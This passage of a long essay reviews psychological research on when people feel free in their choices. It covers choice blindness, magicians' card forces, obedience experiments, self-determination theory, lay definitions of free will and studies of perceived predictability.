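- In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about one adolescent in ten noticed at once, but more than half were counted as having noticed in hindsight.

The last result makes the low figures hard to interpret. Some people may notice and be too polite to say so, while others may claim to have noticed once someone suggests it.

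In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) secretly changed people's answers about politics in Argentina. People were less confident about the changed answers, even those they accepted as their own. Their voting intentions stayed the same, unlike in an earlier Swedish study. In *The right face at the wrong place* by Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), people made the opposite error, confidently rejecting the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong movement. People may therefore recognise a choice as theirs partly by how they reached it.

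In a well-known 1975 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Some picked their own ticket and others were handed one. When she later asked what they would sell it for, those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. She attributed the difference to an "illusion of control", in which people feel they can influence an outcome that depends on chance. But people may also ask a high price because they have grown attached to a ticket, without thinking it more likely to win.

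In 2021 Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons published 17 experiments with more than 10,000 people. Letting people choose rarely made them think they were more likely to win, unless choosing really did improve their chances. When choosing seemed to raise their confidence without improving their chances, the researchers traced the effect to people who already believed that some options were luckier than others. So Langer's result looks like much weaker evidence that the mere act of choosing makes people feel in control of chance.

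### The spectator and the person under orders

Another person has arranged the situation of both a magician's spectator and a participant in an obedience experiment, but only the participant can see this. Pailhès and colleagues came close to isolating this difference in an experiment with 84 people and four holiday destinations. They used equivoque to force Paris on half of the people. They told the other half at the start, "For this exercise, you are going to have Paris," but still asked them to touch two destinations and then one.

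The people who didn't know rated their freedom at 87 and the impact of their choices at 62. Those who had been told rated them at 76 and 44, so knowing the outside cause made a fairly modest difference. The told group's impact rating of 44 is odd, because touching the cards had no effect and the experimenter had said so. It is also close to the 47 that people gave in the Criss-Cross experiment, so ratings in this range may not mean much.

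Eleven of the 44 people in the told group forgot what the experimenter had said. Compared with the people she had tricked, these eleven agreed slightly more strongly that they had chosen Paris. Pailhès and colleagues suspect that a written prediction, "You will choose Paris", distorted their memory. But people gave this rating before they opened the prediction, so the prediction can't explain it.

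| | Who picks the movement? | Does it settle the result? | Does the person know this? | What do people report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spectator in the Criss-Cross force** | The spectator | No | No | As much control as after a real cut |
| **Participant promised Paris** | The participant | No | Usually | Somewhat less freedom and impact |
| **Agent under orders** | The experimenter | Yes | Yes | Far less responsibility |

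Of the three, only the agent under orders makes a movement that determines the result, because her keypress really delivers the shock. Yet in Caspar and colleagues' early experiments, agents under orders felt less than half as responsible as agents who chose. The people who were promised Paris, by contrast, could still touch whichever card they liked. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that losing the choice matters more than seeing an outside cause.

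Forcing also gives Spinoza some support, since the spectator feels free and doesn't know what influenced his choice. The Paris experiment can't test whether that ignorance explains the feeling, because its participants learned that their choice would make no difference, not what had caused it. Pailhès and Kuhn could test this with the position force by asking people how free they had felt, explaining that most people take the card that is easiest to reach, and then asking again.

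### How far the failures reach

Wegner and Wheatley compared the feeling of will to a magic trick, in which the audience sees a rabbit come out of an empty hat but doesn't see how it got there. Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, found Wegner's evidence that conscious will is an illusion fascinating but inconclusive. Walter (2014), in *Willusionism, epiphenomenalism, and the feeling of conscious will*, concluded that no experiment shows that our conscious thoughts have no effect in a way that would make free will an illusion.

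Wegner was once working the joystick of an arcade game in a toy shop when he realised that the screen was only showing a demonstration. He took this as a case of thinking he was doing something when he wasn't. Reimer recounts the reply of two critics, Walter and Timothy O'Connor, that Wegner really was moving the joystick and was wrong only about what it did. Similarly, the spectator who cuts the deck really does cut it and is wrong only about what the cut does.

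A short calculation shows how much such errors matter. Suppose that you feel that your cut determined which card you got. By Bayes's rule, the odds that it did are

odds beforehand × (chance of the feeling if it did ÷ chance of the feeling if it didn't).

In the Criss-Cross experiment the fraction in brackets was close to 1, so the feeling added almost nothing to what people would have assumed anyway. Someone who trusts the feeling will be right about 999 times in 1,000 if only one deck in 1,000 is rigged, but only about half the time if a magician is forcing every second deck. In other situations the fraction is far from 1, since few people who have been shoved feel that they stepped forward, so there the feeling is better evidence. The experiments show that a feeling of authorship is weak evidence about results when somebody else has a reason to fix them and can do it out of sight, as a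 shopkeeper or a campaigner sometimes can.

People may also be able to make themselves harder to steer. In the second position-force experiment, 60% took the third card when the experimenter asked them to push a card, but only 36% did when she asked them to choose a card and then push it. The people she asked to choose also felt freer. In the first experiment, the same change of wording also made right-handed choices less predictable, but it did not change how free people felt.

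## What do people report about the times they felt free?

Spectators of a magic trick rate how free they felt about a choice that took a few seconds and hardly mattered to them. To learn when people feel free in the rest of their lives, psychologists have collected their stories and asked them to rate situations and decisions.

*The Phenomenology of Free Will* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2004) summarizes an early study that Malcolm Westcott published in 1988. Westcott described seven kinds of situation and asked people how free they felt in each. They gave the highest ratings to taking steps towards a long-term goal, having no responsibilities, and exercising a skill. They gave the lowest to deciding between two important options that seemed equal. When people described feeling unfree, they most often mentioned being stopped by something outside themselves. Others mentioned a vague unpleasant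 feeling, or conflict and indecision.

Nahmias and colleagues think the three highest-rated situations roughly fit decisions people make with confidence. That seems right for the situations involving goals and skills, but someone without responsibilities may not be deciding anything. Westcott's interviews included the question "Under what conditions do you feel free?", which people can answer by describing the first day of a holiday.

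### Torn between two options

Some philosophers regard Westcott's lowest-rated situation as the best example of free will. Libertarians, who hold that people have free will and couldn't have it if earlier events determined everything, tend to point to choices that could go either way. Peter van Inwagen thinks that people exercise free will only on the rare occasions when even careful thought doesn't make it obvious what they ought to do. Compatibilists, who think that free will could exist in a determined world, prefer examples of confident decisions, like Luther's. Both sides say that choosing feels the way their theory implies, usually citing their own experience.

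Honoria Wells published better evidence in a 1927 book. She and five other trained observers learned the tastes of eight liquids with nonsense names. Over hundreds of trials, they chose one of two liquids to drink and immediately reported everything that had gone through their minds. When the two were about equally pleasant or unpleasant, they reported discomfort and confusion, and one described "a great feeling of impotence".

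But they could also feel passive when the choice was easy. One observer drank a liquid called Ziv with pleasure and reported that the attraction had seemed to come from the liquid, "rather than my determining it". This person clearly wanted the drink but did not feel like the one who chose it. Later, when the observers said that they were missing something in the choice, Wells told them to watch for it. They soon began to report a "consciousness of action", a term from the theories they had studied. They may have learned to notice a faint experience, or only what to call it.

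*The experience of freedom in decisions* (Lau, Hiemisch and Baumeister, 2015) reports six experiments comparing two explanations of why people feel free. On the process model, people feel free because of how they choose, for instance by weighing competing reasons. On the outcome model, they feel free because the decision brings them something good, or they expect it to. The results strongly favoured the outcome model.

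*On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action* (Baumeister, Lau and colleagues, 2018) describes studies in which researchers varied the number and variety of options, how uncertain the results were, whether reasons conflicted, whether one option was clearly best, how hard the decision was, and whether people had to hurry. These factors generally made no difference to how free people felt, and some made them feel less free. People felt freest when they got a good result with little effort.

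This counts against the ignorance account. On that account, people with conflicting reasons and no favourite should feel freer than people with an obvious favourite, because they presumably have less idea what they will choose. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments varied the decisions and not how much people knew about what they would choose.

Baumeister and colleagues suspect that ordinary people misunderstand free choice, based on a theory that Lau and Hiemisch set out in *Functional Freedom* (2017). Lau and Hiemisch think that people have the most freedom in hard choices, provided that they reflect and reason well. Almost anyone offered a good apple and a rotten one takes the good one, so the options practically determine the choice. Someone choosing between giving the main speech at a conference and sailing with a friend they haven't seen for years has to settle it themselves.

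People who feel free when they take the good apple needn't be mistaken, though. Lau and Hiemisch also remark in *Functional Freedom* that most people associate freedom with doing what they want and meeting no obstacles, and by that standard they are right about the apple. The mismatch shows only that their feeling doesn't track the capacity that interests Lau and Hiemisch.

### Thinking it over

Written accounts give a different impression from ratings. In 2011 the psychologists Tyler Stillman and Roy Baumeister and the philosopher Alfred Mele compared people's descriptions of free and unfree acts from their own lives. According to *Belief in Free Will*, an overview from the existential psychology society ISSEP, people who described feeling free emphasized that they had deliberated, acted with conscious intent, reached their goals and behaved morally.

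Lau's experiments also link feeling free to reaching goals, but they don't show deliberation to be as important. The difference may come from asking people to write about a free act. They will probably choose one worth writing about, such as leaving a job or a marriage, and people tend to think about such things for a long time. Hardly anyone would write about buying a newspaper, even if they felt completely free as they bought it. Deliberation may therefore be common in these stories because they tend to be about important decisions.

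In *Responsibility Without Freedom?*, a 2019 study, some participants judged how free various acts were and others judged how responsible the person was. Participants rated people who deliberated before acting as more responsible than people who acted spontaneously, but less free. The difference was 0.56 standard deviations for responsibility, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' standards, and 0.26 for freedom. Perhaps participants thought that someone who needs to deliberate is under some pressure, while a spontaneous person does as they please. In Pailhès and Kuhn's card experiments, people's ratings of how much they had deliberated were unrelated to how free they felt overall, though choosing among four face-down cards requires little thought.

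The stories Stillman collected may partly reflect what people think a good example of free will should contain. That would also explain the moral behaviour in them. Someone who felt free while writing a vicious letter might not offer it as their example.

### Origins and pawns

In *Personal Causation* (1968), the psychologist Richard deCharms named two ways people experience their own behaviour. People who feel like origins see their behaviour as their own choice, while those who feel like pawns think outside forces are moving them. The terms are still used, and In-Mind's *The Ghost in the System* remarks that we ordinarily treat each other "as if we are origins rather than pawns".

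A pawn in this sense is much like a cog, except that the feeling can come from anything, including an illness or a landlord, and not only from being part of an organisation. The term describes how a person feels, so someone with plenty of actual control may still feel like a pawn.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built on the idea in self-determination theory, which they developed from the 1970s onwards. They replaced the two types with a scale of reasons for acting, from external pressure to full endorsement. Suppose that a ward manager orders a nurse to wash his hands before he touches each patient. He might obey for any of these reasons:

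- **External regulation:** he wants to avoid a reprimand or earn a bonus.
- **Introjected regulation:** he would feel guilty or ashamed if he didn't.
- **Identified regulation:** he thinks that it prevents infections, which matters to him.
- **Integrated regulation:** it fits the kind of nurse he wants to be and everything else he values.
- **Intrinsic motivation:** he enjoys doing it, which is unlikely with hand-washing.

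Researchers usually ask people how far they agree with reasons of each kind. One common score leaves out integrated regulation, which is hard to tell apart from identified regulation, and combines the others:

score = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

If the nurse rates these four reasons at 1, 7, 3 and 2 out of 7, his score is 2 + 7 − 3 − 4 = 2. If the clerk in the benefits office rates her reasons for following instructions at 1, 2, 1 and 6, her score is 2 + 2 − 1 − 12 = −9. Both obey every time, but the theory implies that the nurse obeys willingly and will feel that the act is his own, even though it wasn't his idea and he would be in trouble if he refused.

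This explains the clerk's reluctant colleague better than the philosophical accounts of identification did. She endorses her decision to refuse a deserving claim, but she does it for her salary, an external reason. But the theory may predict that too many people feel unfree, since plenty of people work mainly for money and don't feel like pawns. Deci and Ryan can reply that a reward undermines autonomy only when people experience it as controlling them, but then the reward itself no longer explains the feeling.

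Brainwashing is another difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes it as one of philosophers' favourite examples of what destroys self-government, and says they disagree about why some influences do this and others don't. A thoroughly brainwashed recruit would endorse every order and score as highly as the nurse. He might well feel free, so the example doesn't count against the score as a measure of feeling. But the score doesn't measure whether people came to their values in a way that makes obeying an exercise of their own judgement.

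Acting willingly also differs from having a choice. In *Bad is freer than good*, Feldman, Wong and Baumeister (2016) told 301 people about a doctor whose chief of surgery orders him to prescribe a drug. The versions varied in whether the doctor liked the patient and whether he knew the drug would cure or kill her. People rated his choice from 0 ("had to prescribe") to 100 ("could have chosen NOT to prescribe"). The better they thought his action, the less choice they tended to say he had (a correlation of −0.27). A doctor ordered to cure a patient he likes obeys very willingly, yet people would probably give his choice a low rating.

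### What people mean by free will

Some of these differences may come from the words used. In 2010 Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked students in Oregon to explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. Of the 180 who gave usable answers, 65% mentioned making a decision or choice, 33% mentioned doing what one wants, and 29% mentioned being free of constraints. Hardly anyone mentioned uncaused choices. Feldman and colleagues interpret this research as showing that most people think having free will essentially means being able to choose to act differently.

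Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele argued in 2018 that ordinary people take free will to be a lack of constraint and don't think it requires a soul. In *What Does "Free Will" Mean?* (2025), Vonasch, Danielson and Mele tested a stricter definition by the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who thinks free will could exist only if nothing beyond our control influenced our neurons. They had 197 Americans read about five influences that people don't control.

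| Influence | Agreed that the person had free will |
|---|---|
| A taste in films that people don't fully control | 92.4% |
| An advert that makes people slightly more likely to visit Hawaii | 87.3% |
| A gene that makes people slightly more likely to graduate | 79.2% |
| The neurons that people need in order to see colours | 73.1% |
| A drug that makes people decide whatever somebody suggests | 17.8% |

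Some of the questions are easy to agree with. Everyone who sees colours has the neurons described, so asking whether people with those neurons have free will is almost the same as asking whether anyone does. The question about the drug is more useful. Scientists give the drug to an honest man called John and suggest that he keep a $20 bill that somebody has dropped. He considers returning it but decides to keep it. Most participants denied that he had free will, but he may have felt as free as a magician's spectator does. So the survey shows when people call somebody else free, and participants could base that judgement on facts about John that he didn't know.

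Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 students who hadn't yet studied the problem of free will what they have in mind when they think "I could have chosen otherwise" after a tough decision. For 62%, it meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as what they wanted or what came to mind. Another 35% thought that they could have chosen otherwise with everything exactly the same. In *The Experience of Free Agency*, Deery and Nahmias (2023) add that participants in other experiments did report this second kind of experience, and that the few existing studies don't settle the matter.

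In 2014 Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter asked whether perfect prediction takes free will away. People read about a future scanner that lets scientists foresee every decision a woman makes before she is aware of making it. Most still thought she acted of her own free will, unless the scientists could also manipulate her decisions. This suggests that people care more about whether anyone interferes with a choice than about whether anyone can foresee it. The result doesn't refute the ignorance account, because the woman herself doesn't know the forecast.

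### One's own future and a roommate's

The best evidence for a link between freedom and unpredictability comes from *People believe they have more free will than others* (2010), by the psychologists Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler. According to Inside Science's *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will* (2010), they ran four experiments:

1. Fifty students rated how predictable certain decisions were, such as their own choice of career or their roommate's. On a seven-point scale, they considered their own lives about one point less predictable.
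2. Twenty-eight restaurant workers said which paths were open to them and to their peers. They thought that they had more.
3. Fifty students did the same, with a similar result. The extra paths included bad ones, so people weren't simply being optimistic about themselves.
4. Fifty-eight students explained what would determine behaviour on a Saturday night or after college. They saw their own as driven mostly by intentions and desires, and their roommates' mostly by personality.

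Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024), in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, repeated the first experiment three times. With 47 students in Hong Kong, the difference was nearly as large as in the original. With 126 American students, it was much smaller and only just detectable. In the third and largest study, 424 people rated either themselves or someone close to them, and the average was 3.27 for themselves and 3.58 for the other person. Another 434 people rated both, and both averages were 3.44.

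The belief that one is less predictable than others therefore seems rather weak, since people drop it as soon as they compare themselves with others. Chandrashekar and colleagues think that people overlook the inconsistency until they see both questions together. If people had held the belief to flatter themselves, they would presumably have kept it. The ignorance account has to explain something more stable than this belief, because people don't stop feeling free when they remember that their friends choose too.

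It is also unclear whether the ratings measure freedom. The questions covered whom people would marry and a failure in dating, which both depend as much on someone else's decision as on one's own. People may therefore have called these things unpredictable because they felt they had little say in them. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that participants may also have thought their friends were bad at predicting. People rated the future as less predictable than the past in every study, but this does not imply that they were less free in the past.

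Pronin and Kugler's other experiments come closer to openness. A person who sees several paths ahead and expects to take whichever one they want does not merely lack information. The fourth experiment supports this reading, because people linked their own behaviour to their intentions, which they know about. Westcott's participants felt freest when working towards a long-term goal, which also requires some idea of what one will do.

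### Feeling free and feeling good

Pronin and Kugler's main finding doesn't always hold, either. In the fourth of five experiments by Feldman and colleagues, 212 students described a recent occasion when something they did affected another person, or something another person did affected them. The students thought the other people had been more able to act differently than they had been themselves. Feldman and colleagues suggest that we easily recall the circumstances that limited us but usually don't know what limited others.

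The students also thought that people had been more able to act differently when they had done something bad, such as making noise at night, than when they had done something good. In another experiment, 204 people read that they or somebody else had risked an uncertain treatment to save 600,000 people from an epidemic. The decision was always the same, but those who read that everyone had died agreed more strongly that the person could have chosen differently than those who read that everyone had survived.

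This is compatible with Lau's finding that people feel freest when things turn out well, because the researchers asked different questions. Feldman and colleagues avoided the words "free will" and asked whether the person could have chosen differently, and bad results make people look for what they should have done instead. Lau and colleagues asked how free a decision felt. Someone who loses their savings on a bad investment may insist that they could have chosen otherwise, and so blame themselves, without remembering the decision as a moment of freedom.

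This makes ratings of felt freedom hard to interpret, because people who say they felt free may partly be reporting that they were pleased. Westcott's participants described some of their unfree moments as merely unpleasant, which suggests that they also confused freedom with pleasure. But pleasure can't be the whole explanation, because people in the Paris trick who had followed instructions felt less free than those who thought they had chosen, though both groups got the same holiday.

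Belief in free will may also affect how people feel. *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research in which people with a stronger belief in free will felt better in everyday life, and encouraging the belief may have improved how they felt. The second result calls for some caution. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis which found that researchers can temporarily change people's belief in free will, but found no evidence that this affects anything else.

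Where people live may also matter. Vonasch and colleagues questioned only Americans, and Pronin and Kugler also worked in the United States. Americans may be quicker to connect freedom with having many options or no responsibilities. Someone who grew up thinking of freedom as being able to do their duty might give the highest rating to a situation that Westcott's participants found confining. Results in Hong Kong on how predictable people think they are were similar, which is slight evidence against a large difference, but they came from 47 students who were studying how people make judgements.

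Memory adds a further problem, because people who write about a free act already know how it turned out. If it went well, they may remember more planning and less doubt than there was. Asking people straight away leaves little time for hindsight. In *Brain correlates of subjective freedom of choice*, participants in a scanner chose a number from a grid and then immediately rated how free the choice had been. The results suggested that the feeling might not come from the brain circuits that select an action, but a number on a grid matters even less to people than a playing card.
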